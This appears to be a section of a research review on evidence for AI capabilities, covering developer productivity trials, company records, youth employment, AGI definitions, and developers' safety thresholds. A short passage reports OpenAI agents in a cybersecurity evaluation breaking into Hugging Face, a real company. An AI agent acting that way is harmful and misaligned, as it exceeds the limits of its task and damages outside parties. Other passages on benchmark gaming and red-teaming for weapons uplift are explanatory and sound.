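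Part of this is due to the chatbot. Doctors also see patients who don't know which symptoms matter, and part of a doctor's skill is finding out which ones do. A chatbot that fails to do so lacks an ability that the exam did not test. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, by contrast, the AI chose its own questions and received accurate answers.

The study's lead medical practitioner, Rebecca Payne, concluded that AI is not ready to take on the physician's role. She may be right, but the trial compared chatbots with people's usual sources of information, so it doesn't show how doctors would have done with the same participants. The models are also old (GPT-4o came out in May 2024), and a newer chatbot might ask better questions.

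### Experienced developers

The users in METR's software trial were experts. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor. The effect of AI on working time was

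S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had shortened them by 20%. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Coding benchmarks mostly score code on whether it passes automatic tests, but these projects had further requirements. In preliminary trials on several of them, autonomous agents could often write code that did the core job but left out important documentation and tests. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. They also knew the code so well that AI had less to add, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues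 warn that AI could still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. The estimate for the 47 new developers was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

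METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

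A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks where it helps. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. Using AI would cut the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of the four helpful tasks out of the trial, AI cuts the remaining seven hours to six and a half, and the measured saving is about 7%.

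The first trial may have had the same fault. In the forum post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he withheld tasks from the study that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown is therefore a less reliable estimate for all of his work, but this doesn't explain why the developers misjudged AI's effect on the time taken by the tasks they did submit. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them.

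### Records from software companies and developers

If developers won't work without AI, researchers can study what happens when they start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review and then added to the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

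Developers' output rose by a factor of 2.09, but other changes at the company may have contributed. The main estimate of AI's effect by He and colleagues is a factor of 1.46, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI give factors of about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI probably raised output, but its share of the increase is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

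A target gives people a reason to improve the number without doing more work, for example by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against splitting but does not show that the extra code was useful. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later have to reverse a larger share of changes, though this measure would miss many kinds of defect.

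By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. This shows high adoption, but it doesn't mean that AI could do 90% of an engineer's job. The company had given its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than those of a typical firm.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the customer. They combined records of AI use with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together.

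| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They describe each stage with a standard economic formula, which in a simple form with equal weights is

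Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the output of the stage, X is the work that arrives from the stage before, and H is the human effort added. ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other. The estimated elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ), is 0.25, so ρ is −3.

If X and H both start at 1, then Y is 1. Raising X to 2.8 while H stays the same raises Y only to 1.24. Even unlimited code from the earlier stage would raise Y only to 1.26, because people could not process any more. This example assumes equal weights, but any positive weights would give a ceiling. More human effort, or AI that could do the reviewing, would raise the ceiling.

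Demand may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may take longer to find them. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for internal use.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

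Employment records are an even less direct test of capability. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

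The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this pattern does not establish that AI caused the declines.

The main rival explanation is that something other than AI reduced hiring in the same occupations. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Remote work could have a similar effect if it makes beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains after they control for either factor, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. However, the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample. Some of the differences between exposed and other occupations also began before ChatGPT was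 released.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found reduced hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. A fault in one company's payroll data is therefore a less likely explanation. But ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so any decline earlier that year probably had another cause. AI may well explain part of the gap, especially its recent growth, but nobody has established how much.

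The 19% would not measure how AI compares with young workers, even if AI caused all of it. An employer might stop hiring because AI does a beginner's job better, because it does the job worse but far more cheaply, or because managers expect AI to improve.

The term "exposed" can also make these records look like a comparison of abilities. One of the study's main exposure measures comes from GPT-4's judgements of which tasks language models could speed up. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that such ratings can be unstable. Changing only the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers changed more than 20% of its task labels. When the model could consult news reports and research abstracts, fewer than 1.6% changed.

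The ratings based on evidence also agreed better with records of how people use Claude. Mouchel and colleagues treat this as a sign that these ratings are more realistic, but a task may be rare in those records either because AI does it badly or because few people in that job have tried using AI for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar employment patterns with several other exposure measures, so their result doesn't depend on one set of ratings.

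### The Hugging Face incident

Incidents can reveal abilities that no trial was designed to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The incident shows that AI agents could do this. It doesn't show how often evaluations end in a break-in, because 700 out of 1,200 is the share of agents that joined one attack. It also doesn't show how the agents compare with people, because no human team attempted the same attack with the same time and resources.

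### Where trials, records and benchmarks agree and clash

Trials, records and benchmarks all indicate that AI helps most with self-contained work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older projects was too small to distinguish from no effect. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, used projects that were ten years old on average. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, GPT-5 did worse when the instructions left out context. Trials and benchmarks also both show improvement over time. For the developers who took part in both METR trials, the estimated effect of AI changed from a slowdown to a speed-up in about a year, while coding benchmark scores rose.

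Benchmarks and randomised trials can support different conclusions about how much a high score is worth. Part of the difference arises because a trial takes months to run and publish, and by then developers have released better models. But the Oxford-led researchers found a gap between test performance and users' decisions even with the same models. Similarly, Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly for the models' scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. In both cases, the outcome depended on something the benchmark didn't measure, such as a beginner's ability to ask the right question.

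How much this matters for the larger arguments depends on whether the missing step needs a person. An AI that could examine a patient or read the records itself would not need the patient to describe a headache well, but an AI would still need robots or willing helpers to do laboratory work. The trials therefore can't set an upper limit on what AI could do by itself, though they are good evidence against assuming that anyone with a chatbot has an expert's abilities.

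The techno-optimist view depends on the remaining steps also speeding up. The records from GitHub fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that products and adoption lag behind capabilities, since releases rose far less than code. The software company fits it less well, because AI went from writing almost none of its pull requests to writing about 90% within roughly a year. Review was the obvious bottleneck there, and the company handed much of it to automated tools. Developers reversed more changes than before, but the proportion they reversed did not rise. If the review tools catch the defects that matter, the gap between code and releases should start to close. If they don't, the defects will cause failures later, and a count of pull requests would include the repairs as more output.

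## Arguments from many results to general intelligence

In 2026, AI beat licensed accountants at closing a company's books and solved nearly every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But AI agents also spent up to six days on open research questions and wrote papers that experts rejected. Each of these results covers a small group of tasks, so none shows whether AI has general ability. Anyone who claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived or is far off has to combine many results. Researchers do this either with a rule that turns a set of scores into a verdict, or by arguing that general intelligence best explains the scores.

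A rule has to specify which abilities count, which people set the standard, and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, compares AI systems with skilled adults. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The systems of about 2024 had reached only the lowest level, "Emerging". The framework ranks narrow systems separately and classes AlphaGo, a Go program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

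The 50th-percentile standard is much higher than it sounds, because the comparison group of skilled adults changes with each task. A typical tax accountant would be far below average among translators, radiologists or programmers. Nobody matches the average skilled person at most tasks, so a system could be more versatile than any individual and still not qualify as Competent.

The words "most tasks" also leave room for serious weaknesses, since a system could fail completely at the rest. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework allows only two kinds of system, narrow and general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

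### One total for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

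| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total depends heavily on the weights. If only the first four abilities counted, GPT-5 would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and warn that the total can mislead. They write that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full set of scores.

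A score of 100 stands for someone who has mastered every area tested, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a degree. Most graduates would presumably score less, so GPT-5's total also doesn't mean that it can do 57% of what an ordinary graduate can. The paper's results include no scores for people, and in August 2026 the project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the points lets excellent mathematics cancel out missing memory. He suggests a family of averages:

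M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores for the n abilities, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, which Fourati puts at 58% for GPT-5. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which gives 16%, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which gives roughly zero. Fourati's own measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 and gives 24% for GPT-5.

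Fourati's objection is sound, but his numbers depend heavily on how he handles a zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so he replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities have no common unit.

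### A protocol for human-referenced profiles

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose profiling a system across ten faculties instead of giving it a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties. The profile describes what a system can do, regardless of the mechanism it uses. The protocol has three steps.

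1. Test the system on a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and in difficulty for people, and stay private so that developers cannot train on them. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have at least the equivalent of an upper secondary education, such as a US high-school diploma.
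3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues want every estimate to come with its uncertainty, which they say has three main sources. The tasks may be too alike or badly prompted. The tasks may also fail to measure the intended faculty, as when a system with internet access takes a test of historical memory and looks up the answers. Finally, a system may give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

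Sampling error in the human group adds further uncertainty. In a sample of 1,000 people, only about ten are above the 99th percentile, so even a perfect result would hardly show that a system matches the best experts. Burnell and colleagues call for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from a system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties.

An invented example with four faculties shows why they prefer profiles. The figures are percentiles of the human sample.

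| | Reasoning | Problem solving | Social cognition | Learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System B | 99 | 85 | 53 | 3 | 60 |

The two systems have the same average, and both are above the median in most faculties. But System B learns worse than 97% of people. As an office assistant, it might write an excellent report on Monday, receive a correction, and repeat the mistake on Tuesday. The two systems get the same result under a rule based on averages, and also under one that requires the 50th percentile in most faculties. System B fails a rule that requires the 50th percentile in every faculty.

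Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty shows significant cognitive weaknesses. By this standard, the great majority of people have such weaknesses too. If scores on the ten faculties follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, only one person in 11 is above the median in all ten. If the faculties are unrelated, the figure falls to one in 1,024. A lower bar, such as the tenth percentile in every faculty, would be closer to what "as general as a person" usually means.

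The two ten-part schemes also differ in how they treat tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model relies on web search or a huge context window to make up for poor memory, because this hides the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A model with a good external notebook could therefore get a memory score close to zero under the first scheme and a high one under the second.

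### Human comparisons since the proposal

The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are hypothetical. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where good tests are scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Other researchers have since compared models with people on parts of this list, though without percentiles for all ten faculties. *AwarenessBench* (2026) found that leading models matched people on many of the functions it tested, and sometimes did better, but did worse in metacognition and self-awareness. Scores had an average range of 45.27 points among models and 9.44 among human groups. Part of this difference is expected, because averages for groups of people vary less than individual scores do.

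*CogGym* (2026) reran published psychology experiments with models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people's judgements in the same experiments and miss them in the same ones. Their answers were overconfident and varied less than people's, and they agreed with people far less than people agree with one another. These comparisons measure how human-like a model is, but a model could differ from people by being right more often. *CogBattery* (2026) compares the errors and stated confidence of 54 models with human data from the studies that introduced the tasks, so it lacks the single matched sample that Burnell and colleagues want.

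Poor metacognition would matter in practice. An overconfident lawyer, for example, cites precedents that she would look up if she realized she was unsure of them.

### The argument that AGI has arrived

In the *Nature* comment article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They make this argument without a complete profile of the models' abilities. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

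Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. People credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, without examining anyone's brain, and Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to machines. They say that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates.

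Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
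- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because hardly any people reach it.

Chen and colleagues answer a long list of objections, mostly by pointing out that people would fail the same demands. They respond to the objection that models invent facts by noting that people confidently assert false memories. They argue that lacking a body doesn't rule out intelligence, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They also reject the objection that models act only when prompted, because the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it gave accurate answers only when asked. Finally, they deny that models need an inner picture of their surroundings to understand the world, and say that predicting what would happen if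 circumstances differed is enough.

Chen and colleagues have a weaker reply to critics who say that models need vastly more examples than children do. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but general intelligence includes coping with tasks nobody has practised, and a slow learner is at a disadvantage on those.

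Several philosophers replied in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias to require AI to do the physical tasks that humans do. Kenny Easwaran pointed to their assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and set the alternative aside as too far from most discussion of AI.

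Tim Maudlin argues that good output and intelligence are different things. A gigantic table that listed a good reply to every possible typed message would pass any typed test without being intelligent, though nobody could build one. He adds that when we infer intelligence from output, we should use everything we know about the source. A shopper can safely judge at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that people nearby have been making imitation apples. Developers train language models on human writing, so human-sounding conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a stranger. This objection affects the Turing-test tier most. It doesn't apply in the same way to a correct proof of a new theorem, which is correct no matter who or what produced it.

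### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make three main objections in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They cite in support the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Marcus co-authored.

Critics argue that developers can game benchmarks by training on the test or on very similar material. Programs passed versions of the Turing test long before GPT-4.5 by exploiting gullible judges. In medical studies, models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that diagnoses correctly without the information it should need is probably relying on some other clue.

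They also object that similar outputs can have very different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. More recently, models and people rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often agreed. But when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.

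They also say that current systems lack what the term AGI originally meant: robustness across environments, reliable performance in new situations and autonomous pursuit of goals. They add economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The economic evidence is weak because productivity also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganise around it.

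The objection about causes is also weaker on its own than it seems. If a system did every new task as well as a person, a hospital that wanted diagnoses or a company that wanted software would have no reason to mind that its inner process was different. Causes matter because they help predict what happens on tasks nobody has tested. A pigeon's skill with photographs would be far more impressive if it extended to sculptures and written descriptions. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether performance holds up on new kinds of tasks.

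### What the rival explanations predict

The main rival to general intelligence is broad coverage: developers have trained models on so many kinds of task that most tests resemble something in the training. With G for general intelligence, C for broad coverage and E for the evidence, Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(G | E) / P(C | E) = [P(G) / P(C)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | C)]

The last ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours G. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing a professional exam if G is true and a 60% chance if C is true. A pass then multiplies the odds on G by 1.5. Ten passes would multiply them by about 58 if the results were independent, but under C they are not, because a model trained on ten professions' textbooks would be likely to pass all ten exams. Ten passes might therefore favour G little more than one does. Chen and colleagues are right that evidence accumulates,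 but it does so slowly when the same rival explanation accounts for all of it.

Tests are much more informative when the two explanations, broad coverage and general intelligence, predict different results. If broad coverage alone explains the models' success, their performance should drop sharply when a task takes an unfamiliar form, even if people find the new form no harder. If models have general intelligence, their performance should drop about as little as people's does.

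In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's uninstructed games under the standard harness, which would be surprising if models could only repeat what they had practised. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored only 24% on the private puzzles of an earlier version. The claim that models cannot handle novelty at all is therefore out of date. But OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games, as anyone who attributes such results to broad training coverage would suspect.

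Kirgis and colleagues set agents to work on unpublished research questions. The agents did the engineering well but made poor decisions about what was worth pursuing, which is closer to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues would predict. METR similarly found that models' judgement lags behind their coding. The agents' failure is weak evidence, though, because no people attempted the same questions.

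Neither side of the *Nature* exchange is easy to refute. Chen and colleagues say that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, so it is unclear what failure would count against them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues name their criteria but give no test or score that would satisfy them, so they could dismiss any success as another gameable benchmark. Each side could commit to a prediction about held-out tasks of the kind that Burnell and colleagues propose. Chen and colleagues might predict that models will not score in the bottom tenth of the human sample on any faculty. Their critics might predict that models will lose at least twice as many points as people when the task format changes.

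### Whose intelligence, and whose definition

Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". He is comparing LLMs with one person at a time, and no person can do everything that people can do. On that reading, a model may have gaps, as long as they are no worse than the gaps in people who count as generally intelligent. DeepMind's Levels of AGI sets a standard closer to the combined abilities of many specialists. A system could meet Chen's standard and fail DeepMind's even if everyone agreed on what it can do.

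A score of zero for long-term memory storage is still a large gap on either reading. People with severe amnesia can reason and converse, so the gap need not rule out general intelligence. But they usually cannot hold a job that requires them to learn from the previous week's work, so the gap matters for the capability premise, which is about what systems can do.

Aguilera Briones examined the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human psychology or efficient learning did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so a second assessor might disagree on the details. The *Nature* exchange is good evidence for his broader conclusion that more capability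 data will not settle the argument by itself.

Each side also accuses the other of moving the standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess stopped counting as a proxy for thought after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss a skill as mere mechanism whenever a machine acquires it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite charge, that recent writers have weakened the definition of AGI until current systems qualify, partly for commercial reasons. They give economic definitions as one example. But the earliest known definition, which the physicist Mark Gubrud published in 1997, already included the ability to do people's work, since the systems it described had to be usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence.

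Raising a standard is reasonable when the way a machine passes a test shows that the test didn't measure what it was meant to measure. This was fair in the case of chess, since Deep Blue could do almost nothing else. Raising a standard looks like an excuse when people add the new requirement only after a machine has met the old one.

The definition also has financial consequences. Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and since October 2025 their agreement has required an independent expert panel to verify such a declaration. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The panel could accept all of Chen and colleagues' claims about olympiads and conversation and still find that OpenAI's systems do not meet this definition.

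The blog post *Turing cycles* doubts that the question in the *Nature* headline has one answer, because it considers human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities". The answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Psychologists might reply that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, which is why a single measure of general intelligence is useful for people. Similarly, studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite find that many AI abilities improve with the computing power used in training. But abilities can improve together and still be at very different levels. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, yet it received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

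## Judgements by developers and surveyed experts

Test scores alone don't show whether AI could replace a company's researchers or help an amateur make a weapon. Developers settle such questions by judgement, and people who want a date for human-level AI mostly ask experts. Insiders know things that published tests miss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. But many insiders have a financial stake in the answer, and outsiders can seldom check their claims. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

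### Safety thresholds in human terms

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that link stronger safeguards to capability thresholds, many of which refer to people. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". It also said that the model had not crossed its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which compares the company's progress with what it would have been without AI. The threshold was lower in 2025, when, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, new protections would follow if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

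Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI research if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024.

Both companies' thresholds for biological weapons concern uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

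| Threshold | Human comparator | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | Its own researchers and engineers, and its own pace without AI | Staff surveys, benchmark trends, ratings by Claude, outside review by METR |
| OpenAI, AI research ("High") | A mid-career research engineer who assists each researcher | Research and engineering tests, records of staff use |
| Anthropic, known biological weapons ("CB-1") | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Knowledge tests, trials with people, expert red-teaming (attempts to draw out dangerous help) |
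| OpenAI, known biological threats ("High") | "Novices" with a basic relevant background, using the tools of 2021 | Questions on laboratory work, some with scores from PhD scientists, and expert red-teaming |

Anthropic says it "treats" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it has decided to apply the safeguards. A company can sensibly do this before anyone has shown that novices succeed with the model's help. OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. These decisions are precautions and do not prove what novices can do.

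### A survey of sixteen staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the judgement. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier evidence that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's developer trial, for example, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

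According to METR, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a sample this small. Even if all 15 people who did answer said no, and they were a random sample of staff, as many as 18% of staff might say yes, since a sample of 15 would then contain no yes answers about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.18)¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The survey also measures only opinion about the model, so even a unanimous answer could be wrong.

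METR also objected that Anthropic had focused its argument on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could replace anyone. Later events made this objection more important.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can handle clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence comes from its own staff's use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the available computing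 power had grown too.

The 3.1 figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly reads it as the amount of work that OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers those agents could replace.

OpenAI's data on success rates are more relevant. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests and to estimate how long each request would have taken a person, excluding cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. The definition also covers tasks that take a few days, several times longer than these.

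None of this refutes the claim, because interns need help too. But OpenAI doesn't say how often supervisors step in when human interns do the same tasks, so the intervention rate can't show whether the agents are more or less capable than an intern. OpenAI uses "intern" to name a level of capability, and its measurement included no interns. The definition is fairly modest because it requires human direction. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

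### Anthropic's index and its doubling test

Eleven days later, Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. It divides the work of making Anthropic's models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of each Claude does, on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share of work at level 4 was 1% in March, 12% in May and 26% in August. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached level 5, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

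Claude made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Globaia, which redrew the results, reports that Claude's ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time, while two members of staff rating the same task matched only 35% of the time. This is reassuring about Claude as a rater, but the low agreement between staff is less reassuring about the scale. Claude and the staff were within one level of each other 97% of the time, but the 26% depends on telling level 3 from level 4, so an error of one level there changes the result. The index also records who does the work, not how well they do it. A manager might give a task to Claude because it is cheap, or because all the good engineers are busy.

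Five days after the index came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The model's system card, which reports its safety tests, found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

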